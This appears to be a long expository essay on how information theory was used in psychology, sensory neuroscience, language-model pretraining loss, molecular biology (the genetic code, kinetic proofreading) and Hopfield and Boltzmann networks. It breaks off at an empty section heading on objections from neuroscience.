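Miller's 1956 paper on "the magical number seven" dealt with judgements and memory. When people identify tones by pitch, they rarely confuse two or three, but they make more mistakes as the experimenter adds tones. The information in their answers rises, then levels off at about 2.5 bits, which is equivalent to identifying six tones perfectly. Miller found similar ceilings for other judgements along a single dimension, such as loudness, and called the ceiling the person's channel capacity.

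Miller concluded that short-term memory is limited by the number of "chunks", or familiar units, with little regard to the information in each, rather than by a similar ceiling in bits. He showed that people remember only slightly fewer items when each item carries more information. They can repeat about nine binary digits after one hearing, which is 9 bits. A word drawn at random from a list of 1,000 carries about 10 bits, so a 9-bit store could not hold even one, but people can repeat about five, or 50 bits.

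Chunks are less well defined than bits because what counts as a chunk depends on what the person has learned. If a theorist counts the chunks only after seeing how much someone remembers, the reasoning is circular. Researchers can avoid this by teaching people the chunks before testing their memory. Miller described how Sidney Smith practised translating groups of binary digits into single numbers and could then repeat about 40 binary digits.

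### Why the enthusiasm faded

In a short 1956 editorial, "The Bandwagon" (quoted in Noll's *Claude E. Shannon*), Shannon wrote that information theory had perhaps "been ballooned to an importance beyond its actual accomplishments" and was not necessarily relevant to psychology or economics. He expected many of its concepts to prove useful in other fields, but only through slow work with hypotheses and experiments, rather than by merely translating words into a new domain.

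His colleague John Pierce was blunter, complaining in 1961 that much of what he had read on the subject was "a mere association of new terms with old and vague ideas" (reprinted in Mind Hacks' *information theory and psychology*, 2016). That is fair to some of the literature but not to Hick, Fitts or Miller, who made quantitative claims. The confusion also extended beyond psychologists. In *The Early Days of Information Theory* (1973), Pierce judged most of the papers published on information theory up to 1950 irrelevant to Shannon's work.

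The mathematical psychologist R. Duncan Luce had attended a crowded weekly seminar on information theory at MIT in the early 1950s. In 2003 he asked what had happened to the theory in psychology, and found little left except the word "bit". One of his two reasons, taken from Laming, was that capacity requires very long strings of signals, which psychological experiments rarely allow. This weakens Hick's explanation of reaction times. It does not invalidate Miller's 2.5 bits, because one can calculate the information in a set of answers without assuming that anyone used a code. But Miller's ceiling is then an empirical finding that still needs an explanation, which the term "channel capacity" does not provide.

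Luce thought his second reason was more important. In Shannon's theory the signals are interchangeable, whereas the stimuli in an experiment resemble one another to different degrees. Data that Laming reproduces show how much this matters. Listeners identified ten sound levels, from 68 to 86 decibels in steps of 2. They made 1,720 judgements, of which 822 were wrong, and 702 of the wrong answers named a level next to the right one. The answers contain about 1.65 bits of information about the level. Shuffling the ten labels in the same way for sounds and answers would keep every correct answer correct, but most of the errors would then confuse levels far apart, as no real listener would. The information would still be about 1.65 bits. It accurately summarizes how well people told the sounds apart, but doesn't reflect the most obvious pattern in their errors.

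Luce allowed one exception, the case of only two alternatives, where there are no degrees of similarity to lose. He partly credited this for the success of signal detection theory, which deals with judgements such as whether a faint tone was present. Even there, Laming found that people shift their criterion depending on how earlier trials turned out, so the trials are not independent. *From Efficient Coding to Information Gain*, a 2020 abstract on models of decision making, lists further difficulties, including measuring how uncertain people feel and connecting uncertainty with how good or bad the outcomes are. A one-in-ten chance of losing a pencil has the same entropy as a one-in-ten chance of losing a leg.

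### Efficient coding in the senses

Information theory did better in the study of the senses, where researchers worked out what a good code would look like and then checked whether nerve cells used one. In 1954 the psychologist Fred Attneave pointed out that images are highly redundant. Someone guessing the colour of each square in a picture from the squares already uncovered is nearly always right inside a patch of even colour and goes wrong mostly at edges and corners, so the information is concentrated there. Attneave illustrated this by marking 38 points where the outline of a sleeping cat bends most sharply and joining them with straight lines, which produced a drawing still easily recognisable as a cat.

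The physiologist Horace Barlow proposed in 1961 that early sensory processing removes redundancy, so that nerves can convey the same information with fewer impulses. For example, neighbouring points in a scene usually have similar brightness, so a cell that signals the difference between them needs fewer impulses.

Simon Laughlin tested a precise version of this idea in 1981, in cells that receive signals from the light receptors in a fly's eye. Such a cell's voltage can vary only within a limited range. If the noise is the same throughout the range, the cell conveys most information when it uses every level of response equally often. Let p(c) be the frequency of contrast c in the fly's surroundings, and g(c) the cell's response, scaled to run from 0 to 1. Contrasts in a narrow interval dc are then spread over a range g′(c) dc of responses, and all responses are equally frequent only if g′(c)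 = p(c). The best response curve is therefore the cumulative distribution of contrasts:

g(c) = ∫ p(x) dx, taken over all x up to c

So if a fifth of all contrasts fall within some narrow band, the cell should devote a fifth of its response range to that band. Laughlin measured the contrasts in natural scenes, calculated the response curve that follows from this rule, and found that it closely matched the cells' actual responses.

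This is much better evidence than a fitted logarithm. Laughlin took the shape of the curve from measurements of woodland and lakeside, so he could not adjust it to suit the cell. A different goal, such as minimizing the average squared error in contrast, would have predicted a different curve, with a slope proportional to the cube root of p(c) and therefore less steep in the middle. The match depends on the assumption about noise, and it concerns one kind of cell very near the receptors.

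Economy is less plausible as a general aim further into the brain. The visual cortex has far more cells than the optic nerve has fibres, which would be surprising if the cortex were compressing the signal. Barlow himself wrote in 2001 that he had overemphasized compression, though he still thought redundancy important because an animal needs regularities in its input to learn about the world.

The idea of a neural code has also been criticized by Brette, who argued in 2019 that neuroscientists switch between different meanings of "code". In the technical sense, spikes encode a stimulus if an experimenter can infer one from the other. This is a correlation, and it usually depends on what the experimenter holds constant. For example, a cell in the visual cortex may fire most for vertical edges, but its firing rate also depends on the contrast of the edge. An experimenter who fixes the contrast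 can read the orientation from the rate, but the rest of the brain is not given the contrast. Saying that the cell "codes for orientation" therefore suggests that the brain uses a message that may exist only for the experimenter. Brette also objects that encoding and decoding leave out action. An animal's movements change what it senses next, whereas information in a channel flows only one way.

The neuroscientists David Barack and Andrew Jaegle replied that Brette had misdescribed the causal claims in such work, and that splitting a system into parts and asking what each contributes is legitimate and hard to do without. The example can also be partly answered, because other cells respond differently to contrast and orientation, so cells that receive signals from many of them could separate the two. Experimenters can also check whether the brain uses a signal. In 1990 Daniel Salzman, Kenneth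 Britten and William Newsome applied weak currents to groups of cells in monkeys' brains. The cells in each group responded to one direction of motion, and when they were stimulated the monkeys reported motion in that direction more often. A claim about a code needs this kind of evidence, which a calculation of bits cannot supply. Brette's objection largely does not apply to Laughlin's result, which concerns the fit between a cell and its surroundings and does not depend on how the rest of the brain uses the cell's signals.

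### Errors with costs

A remedy for Luce's main complaint had existed all along. Shannon sketched it in 1948 and developed it in 1959 as rate-distortion theory, which assigns a cost d(x, y) to answering y when x was true. The theory gives the smallest amount of information a channel must carry to keep the average cost below a chosen level. The best channel answers with probability

P(y|x) ∝ P(y) exp(−β d(x, y))

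where β sets how much costs matter compared with economy. The formula has the same form as the Boltzmann distribution, with cost in place of energy and β in place of 1/kT, though nothing here has a temperature. For the sound levels, being 2 decibels out costs little, so a channel with limited information should make many such errors and few large ones. Shuffling the labels would now change the result.

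The psychologist Chris Sims has applied rate-distortion theory to perception and memory. In 2018 he used it to explain Roger Shepard's finding that people's tendency to treat two stimuli alike falls off roughly exponentially with the psychological distance between them. Sims argued that this must happen in any system that uses limited information to keep serious errors rare. Because the explanation is so general, the exponential curve is little evidence of anything special to brains. A stricter test is to fix in advance how serious each error is, then predict how errors change when some become more serious. Without such a restriction, a modeller can pick whatever loss function fits the data. The theory's limit also assumes, as Shannon did, that long blocks of signals are coded together, so a person who makes one judgement at a time may be unable to reach it.

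Noga Zaslavsky and colleagues used a related method, the information bottleneck, to study colour words, also in 2018. A language with more colour words lets listeners work out more precisely which colour a speaker means, but it needs more information. The researchers calculated the best possible trade-off and compared it with records of colour naming in over a hundred languages. The languages differed greatly in how many colour words they had, but most came close to the best trade-off. In *Whatever Happened to Information Theory in Psychology?*, a talk named after Luce's question, Zaslavsky (2024) returned to his argument. The talk used representations of meaning grounded in the world, which have the structure Luce found missing. In 2025 Chen Shani and colleagues made a similar comparison between human concepts and the internal representations of language models. The models' broad categories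 agreed with people's, but the models compressed more and lost finer distinctions, such as how typical a robin is of birds. By this measure the human concepts were less efficient, which suggests that people need concepts for more than compression.

### Prediction as compression

Shannon's theory applies directly to the training of language models. During pretraining, the first and longest stage, a model assigns a probability to every possible next token in a text. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, uses the example "I really like chocolate". The loss for the last word is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave "chocolate" after "I really like". If that probability was one in four, the loss is 2 bits, or 1.39 nats. The average loss over all tokens is the cross-entropy, and perplexity is its exponential. A model with a perplexity of 4 is as uncertain,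 on average, as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens.

The same number is also a code length. *Compression and Intelligence* (Greene, 2026) explains that a token with probability p needs −log₂ p bits, and that arithmetic coding can store a long text within a couple of bits of the sum over its tokens. The receiver needs the same model to decode it. *tufazip* (He, 2026) used a transformer that keeps learning as it compresses to reduce a billion bytes of Wikipedia to 105.39 million bytes, or 0.84 bits per original byte, including the decoder and the model's starting weights. The later weights take up no space because the decoder repeats the learning as it unpacks the file. Long blocks are not a problem here because the whole text is available and nobody is waiting for an answer after each token.

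*Language Modeling is Monotone Compression* (Pass, 2026) proves that next-token predictors are equivalent to compressors that preserve the order of their inputs, so that texts in alphabetical order have codes in order too. This is more exact than the common view that prediction and compression are the same thing. The order condition is necessary if one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and most cryptographers believe they do. In that case, good compression by a compressor that does not preserve order does not guarantee a good predictor.

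Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, made the strongest case for the practical importance of this quantity in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. He argues that most AI methods harness an intelligence that comes from training a compressor on a very large body of data. He published the losses of OpenAI's models and proposed that developers use perplexity for comparisons and shared safety standards. Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed the figures for the evaluation organization METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. The figures cover 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same code from OpenAI's codebase, which the models had not seen in training. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, which means that perplexity fell by about 2% a year before the change and about 14% a year after it.

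We cannot tell from the change in slope what caused it. AI may have begun to speed up AI research. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026), a commenter on the forum LessWrong, suggests a more ordinary explanation that also fits the data, which is that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that GPT-5.2 scored little better than GPT-4, released almost three years earlier. He also points out that OpenAI changed how its models divide text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, so their losses per token cannot be compared directly. If two models each encode a passage in 800 bits, but one divides it into 250 tokens and the other into 200, their losses are 3.2 and 4 bits per token. Dividing by the number of bytes instead would remove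 this difference, but not differences in the text that each company uses for testing.

Loss also doesn't measure what a model learns after pretraining. Developers then use reinforcement learning, rewarding the model for answers that succeed, which teaches it to solve problems and write working code. Kaplan, who published Anthropic's loss curve in response to Pachocki, considers loss excellent for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but sees drawbacks in using it to limit AI development (*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, 2026). *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on an index of capabilities. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning.

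Even within pretraining, the average loss gives every token the same weight, much as Shannon's theory treats signals as interchangeable. In a program of 1,000 tokens, a single token may decide whether the program works. A model that raises the probability of the right token there from 1% to 99% has learned something valuable, but its average loss on the program falls by only 0.0046 nats. Slightly better predictions of the spacing on every line could lower the loss by as much.

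## Entropy and information in molecular biology

Molecular biologists took up entropy and information in the same decades as psychologists. Which of these ideas were useful is easier to judge in molecular biology, because biochemists later found most of the mechanisms that the early theorists had to guess at.

### Negative entropy

A living animal can stay out of equilibrium with its surroundings for years, but a dead one soon reaches it. In *What is Life?*, the physicist Schrödinger (1944) explained this difference by entropy. Everything an organism does produces entropy, and if the entropy accumulated, the organism would reach equilibrium and die. It therefore has to get rid of entropy as fast as it produces it. Schrödinger described this as feeding on "negative entropy", which he equated with order. He meant this literally, with entropy as the physical quantity measured in calories per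 degree. He also mocked menus that list calories, arguing that an adult's energy content stays the same and that one calorie is as good as another.

Schrödinger's *What is Life?* had probably sold about 100,000 copies by the time the molecular biologist Perutz reviewed it in *'What is Life?' Fiction, Not Science*. Physicists had objected to its chapter on entropy from the start. Francis Simon pointed out that the argument could not explain why we eat organic compounds and not charcoal or diamonds. In a note to the chapter, Schrödinger agreed and took back his joke about the menus. He added that he would have discussed free energy, "the more familiar notion", if he had been writing for physicists, but that lay readers would have taken it for another kind of energy.

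Free energy is the better concept, though he did not say so. At constant temperature and pressure, the free energy a reaction makes available is the heat it gives off plus T times the increase in the entropy of the chemicals. Burning 180 grams of glucose makes about 2,880 kilojoules available, about 2,800 from the heat and 80 from the entropy of the chemicals, so the orderliness of the sugar contributes less than 3%. Charcoal also releases plenty of free energy when it burns, but we cannot live on it because we have no enzymes to burn it with, and we could not learn that from an entropy balance.

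Gnaiger (1994), in *Negative Entropy for Living Systems*, presents the later dispute as a conversation between Schrödinger, Perutz and the chemist Linus Pauling. Pauling thought Schrödinger had contributed nothing to our understanding of life, and complained that he never defined the system whose entropy he was discussing. Pauling imagined a cold-blooded animal sealed in a capsule at the temperature of its surroundings. As the animal lives on its reserves, its free energy must fall, but its entropy may rise or fall, so entropy alone does not measure its decline. Perutz added that the free energy in ATP, the molecule that cells use as fuel, comes mostly from heat. Gnaiger answers that the entropy term can reach 40% under the conditions inside a cell, and that the entropy and free-energy accounts agree for an organism in a steady state, since the entropy it must export is tied to the free energy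 it uses.

Schrödinger's entropy balance is correct, but it also holds for a candle flame, which keeps its shape by taking in wax and oxygen and giving off heat. He conceded that one might call his conclusion trivial. Pauling thought the real question was how a cell puts the amino acids of each protein in the right order. The instructions for that come from inside the cell, and no supply of negative entropy from outside can replace them.

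### The code that gave exactly twenty

A protein is a chain of amino acids, and a gene specifies their order by the order of its four kinds of base. Pairs of bases could specify only 16 amino acids, but proteins contain 20 kinds, so each needs at least three bases. There are 64 possible triplets, and in the 1950s nobody knew why they should stand for only 20 amino acids. Crick, Griffith and Orgel (1956) derived the number 20 in *Comma-less Codes*, a note they circulated privately and published the next year. Nothing in the gene marks where one triplet ends and the next begins, so a cell that started one base too late would misread everything. They supposed that only some triplets code for amino acids, chosen so that any triplet straddling two neighbouring ones codes for nothing.

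This rules out AAA, because in AAAAAA a reader could find the word in the wrong place. The same goes for the other three triplets with identical letters, which leaves 60. These fall into 20 sets of three, each made by moving the first letter to the end: ABC, BCA, CAB. If ABC is a word, the message ABCABC may occur. It contains BCA and CAB out of step, so neither can be a word. Each set can therefore supply at most one word, which limits the code to 20 words.

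A code can reach 20 words. Suppose the bases are numbered 1 to 4, and a triplet counts as a word if its middle number is larger than the first and at least as large as the last. There are 2 words with 2 in the middle, 6 with 3 and 12 with 4, which makes 20. A triplet read one place late begins with the last two numbers of a word, so its middle number is not larger than its first. A triplet read two places late ends with the first two numbers of a word, so its middle number is smaller than its last. Neither can therefore be a word.

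The argument had no adjustable numbers, and it produced 20, the number everyone was looking for. Sydney Brenner, who worked on the problem with Crick, told Goldstein (2018, *On Francis Crick, the genetic code, and a clever kid*) that people assumed a scheme that gave 20 had some truth in it. Crick was more careful, writing that the idea might be "complete nonsense" or "the heart of the matter".

In 1961 Marshall Nirenberg and Heinrich Matthaei added a synthetic message to the protein-making machinery of burst bacteria. The message was a strand of RNA, the molecule that carries copies of genes, made entirely of the base uracil (U). *The Dependence of Cell-Free Protein Synthesis in E. coli* (Nirenberg and Matthaei, 1961) reports how much radioactive phenylalanine, an amino acid, ended up in protein. The protein's radioactivity was 44 counts per minute without the strand and 39,800 with it.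 Strands made of other bases had no such effect, and the U strand barely affected how much of the other amino acids ended up in protein.

Nirenberg and Matthaei did not yet know how many bases make a word, but their result conflicted with a comma-free code of any word length above one, because such a code forbids words that repeat a single letter. Genetic experiments by Crick and others soon suggested that words are triplets, so that UUU stands for phenylalanine. They also suggested that cells read the triplets in sequence from a fixed starting point. Crick, Griffith and Orgel had mentioned this possibility in 1956 but set it aside for lack of evidence either way. By 1963, in *On the Genetic Code*, Crick considered all comma-free codes unlikely. We now know that 61 of the 64 triplets stand for amino acids and three mark the end of a protein. Most amino acids have several triplets.

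The match with 20 was poor evidence, partly because theorists knew the answer beforehand and looked for assumptions that would produce it, and partly because several schemes produced it. Crick's 1963 list of rejected codes includes one in which the order of letters within a triplet does not matter. That scheme allows 4 combinations with three identical letters, 12 with two and 4 with none, which also makes 20. Since the two schemes contradict each other, at least one of the matches had to be a coincidence. The target was also partly a matter of judgement, because Crick and James Watson had drawn up the accepted list of 20 amino acids themselves in 1953.

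Later work on the genetic code used numbers more cautiously. Hayes recounts in *Ode to the Code* that in 1969 Cynthia Alff-Steinberger asked whether the real code limits the damage from mutations. She generated 200 random codes by computer and found that a changed letter tended to substitute a more similar amino acid in the real code than in a typical random one. Two hundred is a small sample, but it gives an idea of how often chance alone would do as well, which nobody had worked out for the number 20.

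### Counting the bits in an organism

While others looked for the code, the physician Henry Quastler tried to measure how much information an organism contains. He organised a lecture series at the University of Illinois in 1952 and published it as a book the following year. In one chapter, which The Information Philosopher reproduces, the chemist Henry Linschitz converted physical entropy into bits. Each molecule in a carbon monoxide crystal can point either way, so recording its direction takes one bit. If the directions are random, the crystal should have an extra entropy of k ln 2 per molecule, and measurements of its heat capacity show a discrepancy of about that size. The conversion is sound here because the alternatives being counted are physical arrangements of the molecules.

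Information proved difficult to measure in living things. Quastler and the physicist Sidney Dancoff estimated that the essential information in a germ cell would fill ten million printed pages. According to Hoffman's 1955 review of *Essays on the Use of Information Theory in Biology*, these estimates were "extremely coarse", and Quastler and Dancoff defended them as better than none. Also in 1955, Morowitz calculated 4.6 × 10¹⁰ bits for a typical bacterial cell. That is about 5,000 times more than the genome of the common gut bacterium *E. coli* can store, which is about 9 million bits (about 4.6 million base pairs at 2 bits each). Neither figure is wrong, because Morowitz's measures the order in a whole cell and the smaller one measures the storage space in its DNA. Asimov Press' *How Much Information is in DNA?* points out that "bit" has several mathematical definitions and that the choice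 matters a great deal for DNA.

It is hard to see how such totals could be useful. A bacterium that has just died has almost the same arrangement of molecules as before, and a mutation in a single base can be fatal. Even according to the book's introduction, in The Information Philosopher's *Information Theory in Biology*, most of the papers stop at counts and measures. Nobody used them to derive an experiment whose result could have been different if the total had been ten times larger.

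The vocabulary lasted much better than the calculations. Biologists still speak of code, transcription, translation, messengers, editing and proofreading, which the National Academies list as examples of informal usage. The historian Lily Kay, in *Who Wrote the Book of Life?*, treats this language as a set of metaphors and connects it with the cybernetics and code-breaking of the Cold War. The words could remain in use without the calculations because they had acquired their own meanings. "Translation" now names the process in which a cell builds a protein from an RNA copy of a gene, and a biologist can study it without computing an entropy.

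### Do genes carry information?

Philosophers still disagree about whether genes literally carry information. In Shannon's sense they do, but so do many other things. In many turtles the temperature of the nest determines the sex of the young, so the temperature carries information about sex, as sex chromosomes do in humans. Paul Griffiths emphasised this symmetry between genes and environment. Differences in either one carry information about the adult when the other is held fixed, and Shannon's theory does not determine which is the signal and which is the channel.

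The biologist John Maynard Smith argued in 2000 that genes carry information in a stronger sense than dark clouds carry information about rain. Natural selection favoured a gene's sequence because of the protein it specifies, but clouds are not dark in order to predict rain. On this view genes carry instructions, which can go wrong, while an environmental factor such as nest temperature only has effects. Kim Sterelny was sympathetic, but pointed out that organisms also inherit things other than genes that selection has shaped, and that Maynard Smith's criterion seems to apply to those as well. Peter Godfrey-Smith accepted that genes contain a code, but only for the order of amino acids. He argued that what happens to a protein after that is ordinary chemistry, and that calling it the reading of a message adds nothing.

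Godfrey-Smith's version, in which genes code only for amino acid sequences, is the easiest to defend. With a table of the 64 triplets, a biologist can usually predict which amino acid will change when a base changes, but no such table can predict a person's height from a stretch of DNA. The broader claim that genes also code for traits such as height may still be a reasonable account of what a gene is for, but it is then a claim about natural selection, and Shannon's mathematics does not support it.

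### Bits that tell a cell where it is

Shannon information has been very useful in the study of embryos, where researchers can say exactly what the information is about. Cells in a young fruit fly embryo must become head, thorax or abdomen depending on where they are. They cannot detect their position directly, but they can respond to the levels of certain proteins. Four genes called gap genes are active in broad bands along the embryo. In 2013, Julien Dubuis and colleagues measured how many bits of information the levels of the proteins made from these genes provide about position, treating position as the signal sent and the protein levels as the signal received.

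A gene that was only on in some places and off in others could provide at most one bit. Each gap gene provided nearly two, so the intermediate levels must also be informative. The four together fix a cell's position to within about 1% of the embryo's length. If that error were the same everywhere and followed a bell curve, the four genes would provide log₂(100/4.1), or about 4.6 bits, because a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1% has the same entropy as an even spread over 4.1%. This is almost enough to identify each row of cells uniquely.

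Unlike Quastler's totals, these numbers could have contradicted the common view that gap genes act as switches. They do not show that the embryo uses the extra information, and Brette made a similar complaint about work on neural codes. In 2019, Mariela Petkova and colleagues tested whether it does. They used normal embryos to work out which position each combination of gap-gene levels indicates, then applied the same rule to mutants with disturbed gap-gene patterns. The rule predicted where the stripes of the next set of genes would appear.

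### Paying for accuracy

Cells copy DNA more accurately than the fit between bases can explain. Suppose a wrong base binds less tightly than the right one, by a free energy Δ. If the reaction comes to equilibrium, the proportion of errors is about

f = exp(−Δ/kT)

According to Bialek (2024), in *Moving boundaries*, the usual explanation, that matching bases fit together, gives about one error in 10,000. The observed rate is about one in 100 million, so the explanation accounts for only the square root of the accuracy. At the higher error rate, he adds, almost every gene we inherit would contain a new mutation.

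In 1974 the physicist John Hopfield proposed kinetic proofreading to explain the remaining accuracy. At equilibrium, extra checks do not help, because molecules can enter and leave at every stage and the final proportion of wrong to right molecules depends only on Δ, the difference in their binding energies. In Hopfield's mechanism, the cell uses energy to drive a step that rarely runs in reverse. Molecules that pass the first check can then still fall off, and the wrong ones again do so more easily. If each check lets through a fraction f of errors, two let through f², and each further check multiplies the error rate by f.

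A proofreading step can only approach this factor, and the closer it comes, the more right molecules it rejects. Suppose wrong molecules fall off 100 times as fast as right ones. If a right molecule is as likely to move on as to fall off, half of the right ones pass and about 1% of the wrong ones do, which reduces the error rate 50-fold. If moving on is ten times slower, the reduction is 91-fold, but ten out of eleven right molecules fall off too, and the cell has to spend energy on each new attempt.

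Experimenters can measure this energy use. Hopfield and Tetsuo Yamane studied an enzyme that attaches an amino acid to the carrier molecule that brings it to a growing protein. For each amino acid that stayed attached, the enzyme used far more ATP when the amino acid was the wrong one, as expected if it uses energy on molecules that it then rejects. Kleinfeld (2024), in *Nobel honors for John Hopfield, who ushered attractor dynamics into neuroscience*, writes that energy can raise the precision of such reactions "without bound". That is true in principle, but a cell also has limited time, because it must finish copying its DNA before it divides.

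## Energy landscapes and associative memory

By the late 1970s Hopfield had turned from studying molecules to studying the brain. He wanted to explain associative memory, in which part of a memory brings back the rest, as one line of a song can bring back the whole song. He found the physics he needed in spin glasses, a class of magnetic alloys.

A typical spin glass is copper with a little manganese scattered through it at random. The distance between two manganese atoms determines whether their energy is lower when their spins align or when they oppose each other. *Statistical Physics, Neural Networks, Brain Studies* (Toulouse, 1999) explains why these conditions conflict. Suppose three spins sit at the corners of a triangle, and every pair has lower energy when its two spins are opposed. If the first points up and the second down, the third must align with one of them. Physicists call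 this frustration. Iron has two lowest-energy arrangements, all spins up and all spins down, but a spin glass has a huge number of valleys, which are arrangements whose energy no single flip can lower. Many of these valleys have similar energies. In 1975 David Sherrington and Scott Kirkpatrick reduced the problem to an Ising model with a random coupling between every pair of spins, and Giorgio Parisi solved it a few years later.

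Physicists usually start from the couplings and look for the energy valleys, but Hopfield chose the valleys first, one for each memory, and then looked for couplings that would produce them.

### Hopfield's network

The network that Hopfield (1982), in *Neural networks and physical systems with emergent collective computational abilities*, described has N units, each either active or inactive. Hopfield wrote these states as 1 and 0, but physicists soon switched to +1 and −1, which makes the mathematics simpler. Every unit i receives a connection of weight wᵢⱼ from every other unit j, and the energy is the Ising model's, with weights as couplings:

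E = −½ Σ wᵢⱼ sᵢ sⱼ

Units update one at a time, in random order. Each unit adds up its weighted inputs, hᵢ = Σ wᵢⱼ sⱼ, and takes the sign of the total as its new state. If the total is zero, the unit keeps its current state.

To store patterns a, b, c and so on, one sets the weights to

wᵢⱼ = (aᵢaⱼ + bᵢbⱼ + cᵢcⱼ + …)/N

The weight between two units is positive if they agree in most of the patterns and negative if they usually differ. This is a version of Hebb's rule in which each weight depends only on the two units it connects.

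The energy never rises if the weights are symmetric (wᵢⱼ = wⱼᵢ). When unit i changes, only the terms of E that contain sᵢ change, and with symmetric weights these add up to −sᵢhᵢ. A unit changes only if its sign is opposite to that of hᵢ, so this sum goes from +|hᵢ| to −|hᵢ|, and E falls by 2|hᵢ|. Since the network has finitely many states, it must eventually stop changing.

The proof requires both symmetric weights and one-at-a-time updates. If two units with a mutual weight of 1 start at (+,−) and update simultaneously, they swap values forever. If the weights are asymmetric, so that unit 1 copies unit 2 while unit 2 takes the opposite of unit 1, the units cycle even when they update one at a time, and no quantity can fall at every step of a cycle.

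Suppose a network of four units stores the pattern (+,+,−,−), with weights sᵢsⱼ/4. Each of the six pairs contributes −¼ to the energy if its units have the same relation (equal or opposite) as in the pattern, and +¼ otherwise. In the stored state all six pairs match the pattern, so E = −1.5. In the state (−,+,−,−), the three pairs that include the first unit do not match and the other three do, so E = 0. The first unit's input is ¼ + ¼ + ¼ = ¾, so at its next update it returns to +1 and restores the memory. Any other unit that updates first keeps its value.

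| Units that differ from the pattern | Number of states | Energy | Final state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | −1.5 | The pattern |
| 1 | 4 | 0 | The pattern |
| 2 | 6 | +0.5 | The pattern or its mirror image, depending on which unit updates first |
| 3 | 4 | 0 | The mirror image |
| 4 | 1 | −1.5 | The mirror image |

The mirror image, (−,−,+,+), is an unintended memory. It has the same energy as the pattern because reversing every unit leaves all the products sᵢsⱼ unchanged. These energies are not in joules. Hinton's Nobel lecture slides, *Boltzmann Machines* (2024), define the energy of such a network as minus its "goodness".

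### How many memories fit

Patterns stored in the same weights interfere with one another. When a network of N units is in one of its P stored patterns, each unit's input is its correct value, +1 or −1, plus noise from the other patterns with a variance of about P/N. This noise gives about 0.4% of the units the wrong sign at P = 0.138N, and about 1.3% at P = 0.2N. Each wrong unit also sends wrong signals to all the others, which can cause more errors, so memory may not get worse as gradually as one would expect from these figures.

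In Hopfield's simulations of 100 units, the network almost always recalled 5 patterns exactly. With 15 patterns, about half settled into states with fewer than five errors, and the others ended up somewhere quite different. He put the limit at about 0.15N. Amit, Gutfreund and Sompolinsky (1985), in *Storing Infinite Numbers of Patterns in a Spin-Glass Model of Neural Networks*, calculated it for infinitely large networks, using methods developed for spin glasses. Their order parameter is the overlap m between the network's state and a stored pattern, which is 1 for perfect recall. Without random noise in the updates, it satisfies

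m = erf(m/√(2αr))

where α = P/N, erf is a function derived from the bell curve, and r measures the interference from the other patterns, which grows as errors accumulate. Up to α = 0.138 there is a solution with m close to 1. At the limit itself m is still 0.967, so only about 1.5% of units are wrong. Above it, the only solution is m = 0.

A network of a million units can store about 138,000 patterns. Just below that limit it can recall all of them almost perfectly, but if it stores slightly more than the limit, it can't recall any, including those it stored first. Hopfield suggested capping the size of the weights, so that new patterns gradually erase old ones and the recent ones survive. For recall without a single error, the limit is much lower, at N/(2 ln N) patterns for N units, or about 36,000 in this network.

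The calculation also showed that the stored patterns are the states of lowest energy only when there are fewer than 0.051N of them. Between 0.051N and 0.138N, states that resemble none of the patterns have lower energy. Recall still works in this range because the network starts near a memory and cannot leave the local energy minimum around it, much as supercooled water stays liquid. The network can therefore recall a pattern without finding its state of lowest energy.

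The term "phase transition" is justified because the model has a control parameter, an order parameter that jumps, and a calculation for a network of infinite size. But the capacity of 0.138 patterns per unit applies to random patterns and one learning rule. Elizabeth Gardner showed in 1988 that other rules can store at least as many patterns as there are units. Agreement between theory and simulation therefore confirms the mathematics but is weak evidence of how much brain tissue can store.

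### The Boltzmann machine

Falling into the nearest valley is useful for memory but not for a problem such as finding the best interpretation of an image, where the nearest valley may be a poor solution. Ackley, Hinton and Sejnowski (1985), in *A Learning Algorithm for Boltzmann Machines*, therefore added randomness. In their network, whose units are on (1) or off (0), a unit turns on with probability

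p = 1/(1 + exp(−ΔE/T))

where ΔE is the amount by which turning on would lower the energy. T plays the part of temperature, and the higher it is, the more often the energy rises. If the network runs for long enough, the probabilities of its states follow the Boltzmann distribution. This is not an assumption about nature that might turn out to be false, because the designers chose the update rule to make it true.

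Some units are visible and represent the data, while others are hidden and can capture patterns that involve more than two visible units. Training has two phases. In one, the researcher fixes the visible units to examples from the data and lets the hidden units settle. In the other, all units run freely. Each weight then changes by

Δwᵢⱼ = ε(⟨sᵢsⱼ⟩data − ⟨sᵢsⱼ⟩free)

where ε is a small number and each bracket is the proportion of time that both units are on. The rule follows from the Boltzmann distribution. Raising a weight lowers the energy of every state in which both units are on, which makes the examples more probable, but it also raises the probability of every other such state, and the second term corrects for this. Learning stops when the network on its own produces the same correlations as the data.

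To test the rule, Ackley and colleagues used two groups of four visible units that could communicate only through two hidden units. One unit was on in each group, and the network had to invent a two-bit code to match them. It succeeded in all 250 runs, in a median of 110 learning cycles. The network had to settle 16 times per cycle, so a typical run took about 1,760 settlings to learn four codes. With eight units in each group and three hidden units, the network found all eight codes in 16 of 20 runs, and the median rose to 1,570 cycles. The researchers called the algorithm "very slow".

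Hinton (2007), in *Boltzmann Machines*, gives two reasons why these networks learn slowly. Large networks can take a long time to reach equilibrium, especially if their energy landscapes have many deep valleys, and learning relies on the difference between two sampled averages, which is noisy. Real spin glasses are also extremely slow to reach equilibrium, so researchers took on this difficulty when they borrowed the equations. Backpropagation, which Hinton helped to develop in 1986, avoids it by calculating how each weight affects the error in a network whose signals flow only from input to output, so the network doesn't have to settle.

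Boltzmann machines returned briefly in the 2000s in a restricted form, with connections only between visible and hidden units, so that all the units of one kind can update at once. Hinton used them to find good starting weights for networks with many layers, one layer at a time. Within a few years, faster graphics processors made this step unnecessary. Bialek reports that Hinton called the machines "historical enzymes" in his Nobel lecture.

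### Objections from neuroscience

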